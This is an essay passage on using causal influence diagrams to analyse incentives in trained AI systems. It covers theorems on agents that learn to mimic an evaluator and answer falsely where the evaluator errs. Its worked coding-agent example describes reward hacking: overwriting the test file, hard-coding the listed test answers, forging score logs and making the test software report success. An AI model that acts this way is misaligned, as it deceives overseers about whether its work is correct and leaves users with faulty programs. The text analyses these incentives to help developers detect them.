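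An answer is dishonest only if the agent believes something else, so the proof needs a basis for attributing beliefs to the agent. It uses Richens and Everitt's result that a capable enough agent must have learned an accurate causal model. The theorem therefore has the same restrictions as that result, including that the best policy must depend on how the environment behaves.

Theorem 5.2 is the impossibility result. It has four conditions:

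1. The training objective rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions.
3. The evaluator does make mistakes under some other condition.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable under the training conditions.

Under these conditions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. In the proof, an agent aims to match the evaluator everywhere. Because the evaluator is always right in training, this agent is also optimal there for the goal of giving true answers. An indifferent training strategy may therefore output this agent, which gives false answers wherever the evaluator is wrong.

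### Does the theorem add anything?

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu argued informally that a system might learn to answer as a human evaluator would instead of reporting what it knows. Theorem 5.2 mostly restates this argument. By definition, a strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. So once we know that the evaluation simulator is optimal in training, the fourth condition already contains the conclusion that training may output it.

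The paper's abstract describes a broader result, covering every feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour. But a real algorithm could favour the honest agent even if both agents behaved identically in training, perhaps because honesty was easier to learn. The theorem doesn't estimate how likely this is. It applies only to developers who don't know which agent their algorithm favours, so it wouldn't apply to developers who had evidence about this.

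The formal version does add something elsewhere. Theorem 5.1 isn't obvious from the informal argument, because it separates predictable mistakes, which make dishonesty optimal, from random ones, which may not. Friedl and colleagues also distinguish an honest answer, which reports the system's best guess, from a truthful one, which is correct. A football referee who overrules a correct offside call because of a mistaken belief that the linesmen have taken bribes is honest but not truthful. They prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for sufficiently capable agents whose observations settle the answer, again under the restrictions on Theorem 5.1. The ambiguity result behind Theorem 5.2 applies to any training that leaves two goals open, not only to question-answering.

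CIDs provide the vocabulary here, but their graphical criteria contribute very little. The proof of Theorem 5.2 doesn't use them, and would work just as well with equations for the environment and the two utility functions. The most important feature of the diagram is that it has no direct arrow from the truth to the reward, since developers can't base feedback on something they don't observe.

The formal version also leaves out part of the original problem. Friedl and colleagues assume that the real environment and the system's model of it contain the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. Christiano and his co-authors wanted a system to report what it knows regardless of how training had shaped its internal workings, which might include concepts its developers lack. A code checker might represent programs in terms that don't correspond to "correct"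 and "incorrect". Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that even defining honesty may be difficult in such cases, and leave this to future work.

### What an incentive verdict can support

An analyst could try to repair a diagram by replacing the training reward with the goal the system learned. Suppose developers let the trained code checker attach explanations to its answers, and a persuasive explanation can change the engineer's mind. If the checker learned to agree with the engineer, the graph has a path from the explanation through the engineer's opinion to utility, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on that opinion. If the checker learned to be right about the code, the graph has no such path. The criterion works equally well on both diagrams, but the analyst can't tell from the checker's behaviour in training which one is right.

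A finding of "no incentive" is therefore a claim about the objective in the diagram. It applies to a trained system only if the system maximises that objective. Krueger and colleagues' learners did not meet this condition, because they cooperated to gain later rewards although their objective counted only the current one.

Knowing that an incentive is possible can still be a useful warning about systems that are good at maximising the objective. Engineers who had drawn the long-run rewards of the prisoner's dilemma would have known that cooperation could increase reward, even while ordinary training didn't produce it, and could have checked for it before changing the algorithm. But, as with the bidding agents in the MONA experiments, they could not have predicted from the diagram what training would produce. Developers have to test a particular model to forecast what it will do, and even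 a model that passes may have learned a goal that differs from the intended one only in situations the tests didn't include.

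## What does it take to choose the variables well?

Choosing variables well takes detailed knowledge of the system and a willingness to try rival diagrams, but fairly little mathematics. Nobody has found a rule that picks the right variables, but there are tests for rejecting bad ones, and an analyst can learn most of these tests quickly.

So the critic is largely right that modelling is the hard skill. But that is true of every causal model, and philosophers and statisticians were working on the problem years before anyone used CIDs to study AI systems.

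### When one variable hides two

Suppose researchers want to know whether cholesterol causes heart disease. They measure total cholesterol, which is the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), and they raise it by changing people's diets. In a well-known example by Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. Let's say that each extra unit of LDL causes 2 more cases per thousand people and each extra unit of HDL prevents 3. (These numbers are invented.) Three diets can then raise total cholesterol by the same amount and have quite different effects:

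| What the diet adds | Change in total cholesterol | Change in cases per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of LDL | +10 | +20 |
| 10 units of HDL | +10 | −30 |
| 6 units of LDL and 4 of HDL | +10 | 0 |

The question "what happens if we raise total cholesterol by 10?" therefore has no single answer. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* points out that the ambiguity would remain even without random error or hidden common causes, so a better experiment wouldn't help. The remedy is to replace the total with its two parts. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, a post on the Alignment Forum, draws the same lesson for AI alignment researchers. In its version of the story, studies contradict one another until someone divides cholesterol in two.

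The same thing can easily happen in a CID. A diagram of a subscription site might include a node for the time people spend on the site. People stay longer when they enjoy the posts, and also when they can't find what they came for. Enjoyment makes them more likely to renew and frustration makes them less likely to, so an arrow from time on site to renewals doesn't stand for any definite effect.

A variable can combine many things and still be a good one. The pressure of a gas summarises the movements of a vast number of molecules, but it is a good variable for predicting how far a piston moves, because different arrangements of molecules with the same pressure move the piston equally far. Total cholesterol is a poor variable because its components have different effects.

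Some philosophers, including James Woodward, accept only variables on which interventions are well defined. Philosophers have also suggested that the relationships between the variables should hold in a wide range of circumstances, that it should be possible to set each variable independently of the others, and that the resulting graph should need few arrows. These criteria can conflict. For instance, splitting a node often makes the interventions clearer but adds arrows.

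Such criteria may not settle much. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argued that Woodward's 2003 account of causal explanation placed no effective constraints on the choice of variables. She concluded that the account either gave no reason to prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or favoured explanations that were too high-level. In a CID, the same problem arises when the modeller must decide whether to describe a user by one opinion, fifty opinions or the state of their brain.

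In practice, people often choose the variables they can measure. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* calls this the "tyranny of availability" and argues that modellers should justify their variables by the limits of their measurements, data and techniques. That is sensible advice for a scientist who wants a usable model, but I would be wary of applying it unchanged to safety analysis. A company can count clicks much more easily than it can measure whether its posts are polarising people. If its diagram included only what it could easily measure, it would leave out polarisation, even if that was the effect it was worried about.

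Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, has raised the more basic objection that Pearl's approach to causality starts from variables somebody has already chosen. To see why this matters, suppose 1,000 people answered the same yes-or-no question twice, and their answers are in two columns, A and B, with no record of which came first. Of the 800 people who said yes in column A, 80 said no in column B. Of the 200 who said no in column A, 20 said yes in column B.

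An analyst who considers only A and B can't tell which influenced the other, because an arrow in either direction can reproduce these counts. The analyst can then add a third variable, whether a person's two answers differ. They differ for 10% of people whatever the answer in column A. In column B, they differ for about 3% of those who said yes and 31% of those who said no. The simplest explanation is that A came first and a tenth of people then changed their minds, regardless of their first answer. This could be a coincidence, but it is evidence about the order, and it required no new data.

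### Halpern and Hitchcock on the art of modelling

*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) gives the most useful practical guidance. It is about what caused a particular event, but many of its points also apply to incentives.

They hold that the choice of variables is partly subjective but the arrows aren't, because once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations correctly predict the results of interventions. In their example of a serious traffic accident, a traffic engineer might blame the design of the road, an educator the driver's training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. All four could be right, because each has picked different variables from the same set of facts. *Causes and Explanations*, by Halpern and Pearl, likewise says that the choice depends partly on what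 the model is for.

But a modeller can still choose badly. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. If the model has only three variables (Suzy throws, Billy throws, the bottle shatters), the two children play identical roles, so both throws must count as causes under Halpern and Hitchcock's definition. If the modeller adds variables for whose rock hits the bottle, only Suzy's throw counts.

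Adding variables doesn't always change the verdict. If lightning and a dropped match each start a forest fire, a modeller can insert a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire, and the verdict stays the same. Halpern and Hitchcock suspected but hadn't proved that the verdict changes only when the new variables create a new path, as they do for Suzy and Billy, where Suzy's hit prevents Billy's. They also suggest a test that a lawyer could use in court. If a causal claim keeps switching between true and false as the modeller adds detail, nobody should rely on any one of the models. If it stops switching, that is a strong reason to accept the model at which it stopped.

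A variable also needs the right set of values, which depends on what else the model includes. Suppose a homeowner's front door is stuck and opens only with a hard push. To explain why the door opens, a model needs only two values for the push, "hard" and "not hard". But if the model also includes a burglar alarm that any push sets off, it has to distinguish no push, a normal push and a hard push.

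Another of their examples shows why the recommender's diagram includes the user's opinions twice. A careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May. If he goes, he will leave his campfire burning and cause a fire. With a single "forest fire" variable, the equations contradict each other, because he goes camping only if there is no fire, and there is a fire if he goes. Using separate variables for May and June removes the contradiction.

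*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) warns that choosing variables is a powerful tool that people can abuse, and that a story told in words usually allows more than one choice of variables.

### Advice for influence diagrams

Kenton and his co-authors apply some of these ideas to CIDs. Kenton and colleagues recommend that:

- The variables should represent things the analyst cares about, either because they are valuable in themselves or because an agent could use them to influence something. The posts a recommender selects and its users' preferences are both good examples.
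- It should be completely clear how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. If the diagram includes mechanism variables, the same goes for them.
- The values of a variable should cover every possibility, and no two of them should be able to occur together.
- The variables should be logically independent, meaning that no value of one rules out a value of another.

The last rule comes from Halpern and Hitchcock, who give the example of Martha saying "hello" loudly. If one variable is whether she says "hello" and another is whether she says it loudly, no experimenter could set the first to "no" and the second to "yes". The two are related by definition, so an arrow between them wouldn't represent a causal effect.

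Kenton and colleagues also advise analysts to watch how coarse their variables are and to keep an agent's decision rule separate from its individual decisions. All this is good advice, but it mainly helps analysts exclude variables, and an analyst could follow every rule and still leave out a variable that matters.

Decision analysts, who were using influence diagrams decades earlier, have long regarded structuring a problem as a separate skill from calculating the best decision. In Ronald Howard's clarity test, one of their tools, the analyst imagines a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and future but has no judgement. A variable passes if the clairvoyant could state its value without asking what the analyst meant. "Clicks on Tuesday" passes, but "the user's opinions" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask which opinions and how to score them.

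### A worked example: the coding agent

The following example is invented, but it resembles a common way of training coding agents. A company has an agent write a program, runs the program on a file of tests, and rewards the agent with the share of tests that the program passes. An analyst draws four nodes and three arrows:

- program → true correctness
- true correctness → score
- test file → score

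The program is the decision and the score is the utility. No path runs from the program to the test file, so the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on the test file. A path does run from the program through true correctness to the score, so the graph admits an incentive to make the program correct, which is the result the company would hope for.

Now suppose that the program, when it runs, is able to overwrite the test file. The diagram needs an arrow from program to test file, and this one arrow creates the path program → test file → score. Let's say the agent can submit an ordinary program or one that also tries to replace the tests with a single test that anything would pass:

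| | Inputs it handles correctly | Score if the file is protected | Score if the file is writable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Program that tries to replace the tests | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |

If the file is writable, the agent does best by replacing the tests. To check for an instrumental control incentive, we keep the second program but restore the test file that the ordinary program would have left. The score falls from 1 to 0.5, so the agent has this incentive.

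The analyst could instead have merged the test file and the score into a single node called "test result". If the file were writable, the diagram would have an arrow directly from the program to the test result, in addition to the path through correctness. This diagram would be correct, but it would have no node for the test file, so nobody could use it to ask whether the agent had an incentive to change the tests.

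The decision node's values also have to include everything the agent could submit. If the analyst thinks of "program" as a choice among ways to compute the right answers, overwriting a file isn't an option, and the arrow to the test file will look unnecessary.

### Checking which verdicts survive

The analyst can test the first diagram systematically. Three pairs of nodes have no arrow between them: program and test file, correctness and test file, and program and score. The score comes last, but an arrow between the members of either of the other pairs could point in either direction. That gives five arrows to try one at a time, and each of them corresponds to a fact about the company:

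| Change to the first diagram | What it would mean | Incentive on the test file? | Incentive on correctness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | No | Possible |
| Add program → test file | The program can overwrite the tests | Possible | Possible |
| Add correctness → test file | Developers change the tests after seeing the program's faults | Possible | Possible |
| Add test file → program | The agent can read the tests first | No | Possible |
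| Add test file → correctness | The company treats the tests as its definition of "correct" | No | Possible |
| Add program → score | The program can affect the score by some other route | No | Possible |
| Split correctness into tested and untested inputs | | No | Possible for tested inputs only |
| Merge test file and score | | Can't ask | Possible |

The reassuring conclusion about the test file depends on two arrows being absent from the diagram. An engineer can check the first by looking at the file's permissions, or by submitting a program that tries to write to the file. Whether the second belongs in the diagram depends on how the developers work, and a security engineer who looked only at permissions would probably not think to ask about that.

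Adding an arrow never changes the last column from "possible" to "no", because an extra arrow can't remove a path. For instrumental control incentives, then, the analyst only needs to check whether adding arrows would change the verdicts of "no". For value of information, the analyst has to check the verdicts of "possible" too, because an additional observation can make another one useless, as the high school did for race in the grade predictor.

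Adding arrows one at a time can also miss an incentive that depends on two of them. Suppose the company keeps a log of earlier scores, which the program can't write to and the grading software doesn't read. Adding only an arrow from the program to the log, or only one from the log to the score, doesn't change the verdict on the log. With both arrows, the program can gain by writing a false result for the grading software to reuse.

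Trying every combination of missing arrows soon becomes impractical. A diagram with ten nodes in a fixed order has 45 pairs, and if 15 of them have arrows, there are over a billion ways to add some of the other 30. A shortest-path search is faster. If each existing arrow has length 0 and each missing one has length 1, the length of the shortest path from the decision to the utility through the variable in question is the smallest number of wrongly omitted arrows that would overturn the verdict. That number is 1 for the test file and 2 for the log. It doesn't measure how likely the mistakes are, so a verdict that depends on one omission an engineer has checked is more reliable than a verdict that depends on two nobody has checked.

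### Splitting "true correctness"

The node for true correctness, like the one for total cholesterol, doesn't have one definite effect, a problem only partly visible in the table. Suppose an experimenter has to make a program correct without changing the program. Persuading the customer to want something else would leave the score as it was, but repairing a faulty processor that had been corrupting the program's output might raise it. True correctness would also fail the clarity test, because the clairvoyant would need to know which inputs the analyst had in mind and whose standard of correctness to apply.

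A better diagram has one node for the program's outputs on the inputs in the original test file and another for its outputs on all other inputs. Both are easy to measure, and an experimenter can intervene on either by altering an output before anyone sees it. The program affects both, but only the outputs on the test-file inputs affect the score. The criterion therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on the other outputs, which are the ones most customers will use.

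If the agent can read the tests, it could submit a program that is just a table of the listed inputs and their expected answers. That program would score 1, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary program, but would handle no other input correctly. The first diagram showed a possible incentive towards correctness, which the company could have taken as good news, but the incentive covers only the inputs in the file.

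If the agent can both read and overwrite the tests, the analyst also has to split the test file into two nodes, for the same reason that the camper's forest fire needed two variables. One node represents the file that the agent reads, and the other represents the file at the time of grading. A single node would need arrows in both directions between it and the program, and CIDs don't allow cycles.

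Suppose the company now delays grading for a month, and developers add a test whenever a user reports a failure. This creates the path program → outputs on other inputs → test file at grading → score. If half of the final tests come from the listed inputs and half are a representative sample of the others, the lookup table scores 0.5 and the ordinary program still scores 0.6. The agent now does better by writing the ordinary program. Yet the graph also admits an instrumental control incentive on the test file, just as it did when the program could overwrite the tests. The analyst has to look at which path is responsible before deciding whether the verdict is bad news. (Even the path through other outputs isn't entirely safe, because an agent could also gain by making its faults hard for users to notice.)

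Unlike splitting a node, adding one shouldn't change which existing nodes meet the instrumental control criterion. If it does, one of the two diagrams has a wrong or missing arrow. Suppose a program can make the testing software stop early and report success. Adding a node for the testing software gives the path program → testing software → score. But the diagram without that node should already have had an arrow from program to score, because the program could affect the score by a route other than correctness.

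This gives the analyst somewhere to look for missing nodes. For every arrow that goes straight into the utility, the analyst can ask what steps the influence passes through. For every node without such an arrow, the analyst can ask whether it really has no other route to the utility. The counterfactual oracle's diagram had an arrow from the answer to the reward but omitted the grading machine between them, and anyone who asked how the answer became a reward would have found the machine almost at once. The analyst may still miss something, but these are the places where an omission would matter most.

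### How much mathematics is left?

The coding agent example required only directed paths and some arithmetic. Questions about information require d-separation, which is harder to check by eye, but software can do much of the work. Researchers in the field have released PyCID, a package for this kind of diagram. An analyst can use the criteria without being able to prove that they are complete.

The analyst needs a firm grasp of the difference between observing something, changing it, and asking what would have happened if it had been different. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) calls these seeing, doing and imagining, and illustrates them with a car. A driver may ask what an observation reveals about the car's surroundings, whether braking hard will avoid an accident, or whether the hard braking prevented one. For the coding agent, an analyst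 can learn from records that programs with high scores tend to satisfy customers, and can learn from an experiment whether stricter tests make the programs more satisfactory. The instrumental control incentive belongs to the third category, imagining. When the incentive concerns a test file, we can check for it by restoring the file and running the program again, but we can't do the same with people's opinions.

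More advanced mathematics helps when an analyst wants to simplify a diagram without spoiling it. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a learner that repeatedly chooses a slot machine and receives a reward. In the full diagram, the machine's payout rate affects the first round's reward, and that reward affects the learner's policy in the second round. They remove the first choice and reward, which replaces this path with a direct arrow from the payout rate to the second policy. They then merge the two payout rates into one node and the two policies into another.

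The merged nodes need new definitions. Observing the merged policy means observing the policy in the second round, but intervening on it means setting the policy in both rounds. An analyst who doesn't write this down could easily misread the arrow. Kenton and colleagues hoped to study such simplifications more generally in later work, so for now analysts mostly have to justify each merge separately.

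Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, work in the opposite direction and build large models out of small ones. Their models extend structural causal influence models by allowing inputs for which the modeller gives no equation or probabilities, and which another model can supply later. The models are meant for economics, and a simple example is a consumer who lives for two periods. If the consumer has 100, earns 50 and spends 90, the remaining 60 are savings, which grow to 63 by the second period at 5% interest. The consumer has only one real decision, which is how much to spend now. That choice determines the savings, and the best choice in the second period is to spend everything, so how much to save and how much to spend later only look like separate decisions.

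Savings are also the only link between the periods, so the modeller can solve the second period for every possible amount of savings and then use the answers to solve the first. Benthall and Lujan want this mainly because it makes large models quicker to solve, but it could also help divide up the modelling. One team could model what a program can do to the company's files, and another could model how the files determine the score, with the test file connecting the two models. Each team could then check the part it understands. This would work only if there were no other arrows between the two parts, which is another claim the modellers would be making by leaving arrows out.

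### Do diagrams make analysts better?

Finding out whether analysts reason better with diagrams requires studying people, since neither a theorem nor a training run can show this. A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could teach one of two groups of engineers to draw CIDs, give both groups the same description of a training setup, and count how many known problems each group found. They could also measure how often people in the same group reached the same verdict. Kenton and colleagues support their modelling advice with worked examples, but did not test whether people who follow it draw better or more similar diagrams. Halpern and Hitchcock say of their own guidelines that far more needs to be done if people are going to use causal models in applications.

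Halpern and Hitchcock cite psychology experiments in which people disagree about what caused an event even though they agree about how everything in the story works. In one study, people with different moral views about abortion made different judgements about whether poor care had caused a miscarriage. In another, the story was about a department where administrative assistants were allowed to take pens and professors were not. When one of each took a pen, people were more likely to name the professor's action as the cause of the resulting problem.

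A CID would prevent this kind of disagreement. The criteria don't depend on what is normal or permitted, so two analysts with the same diagram must reach the same verdict. But their views about what is normal could still affect which diagram they draw. An engineer who thinks nobody is supposed to touch the test file may leave out an arrow into it, even though a rule against touching the file doesn't stop a program from overwriting it. These experiments studied ordinary people's judgements about single events, so they are only indirect evidence about trained analysts, but they do give a reason to have two people draw the diagram separately before comparing arrows.
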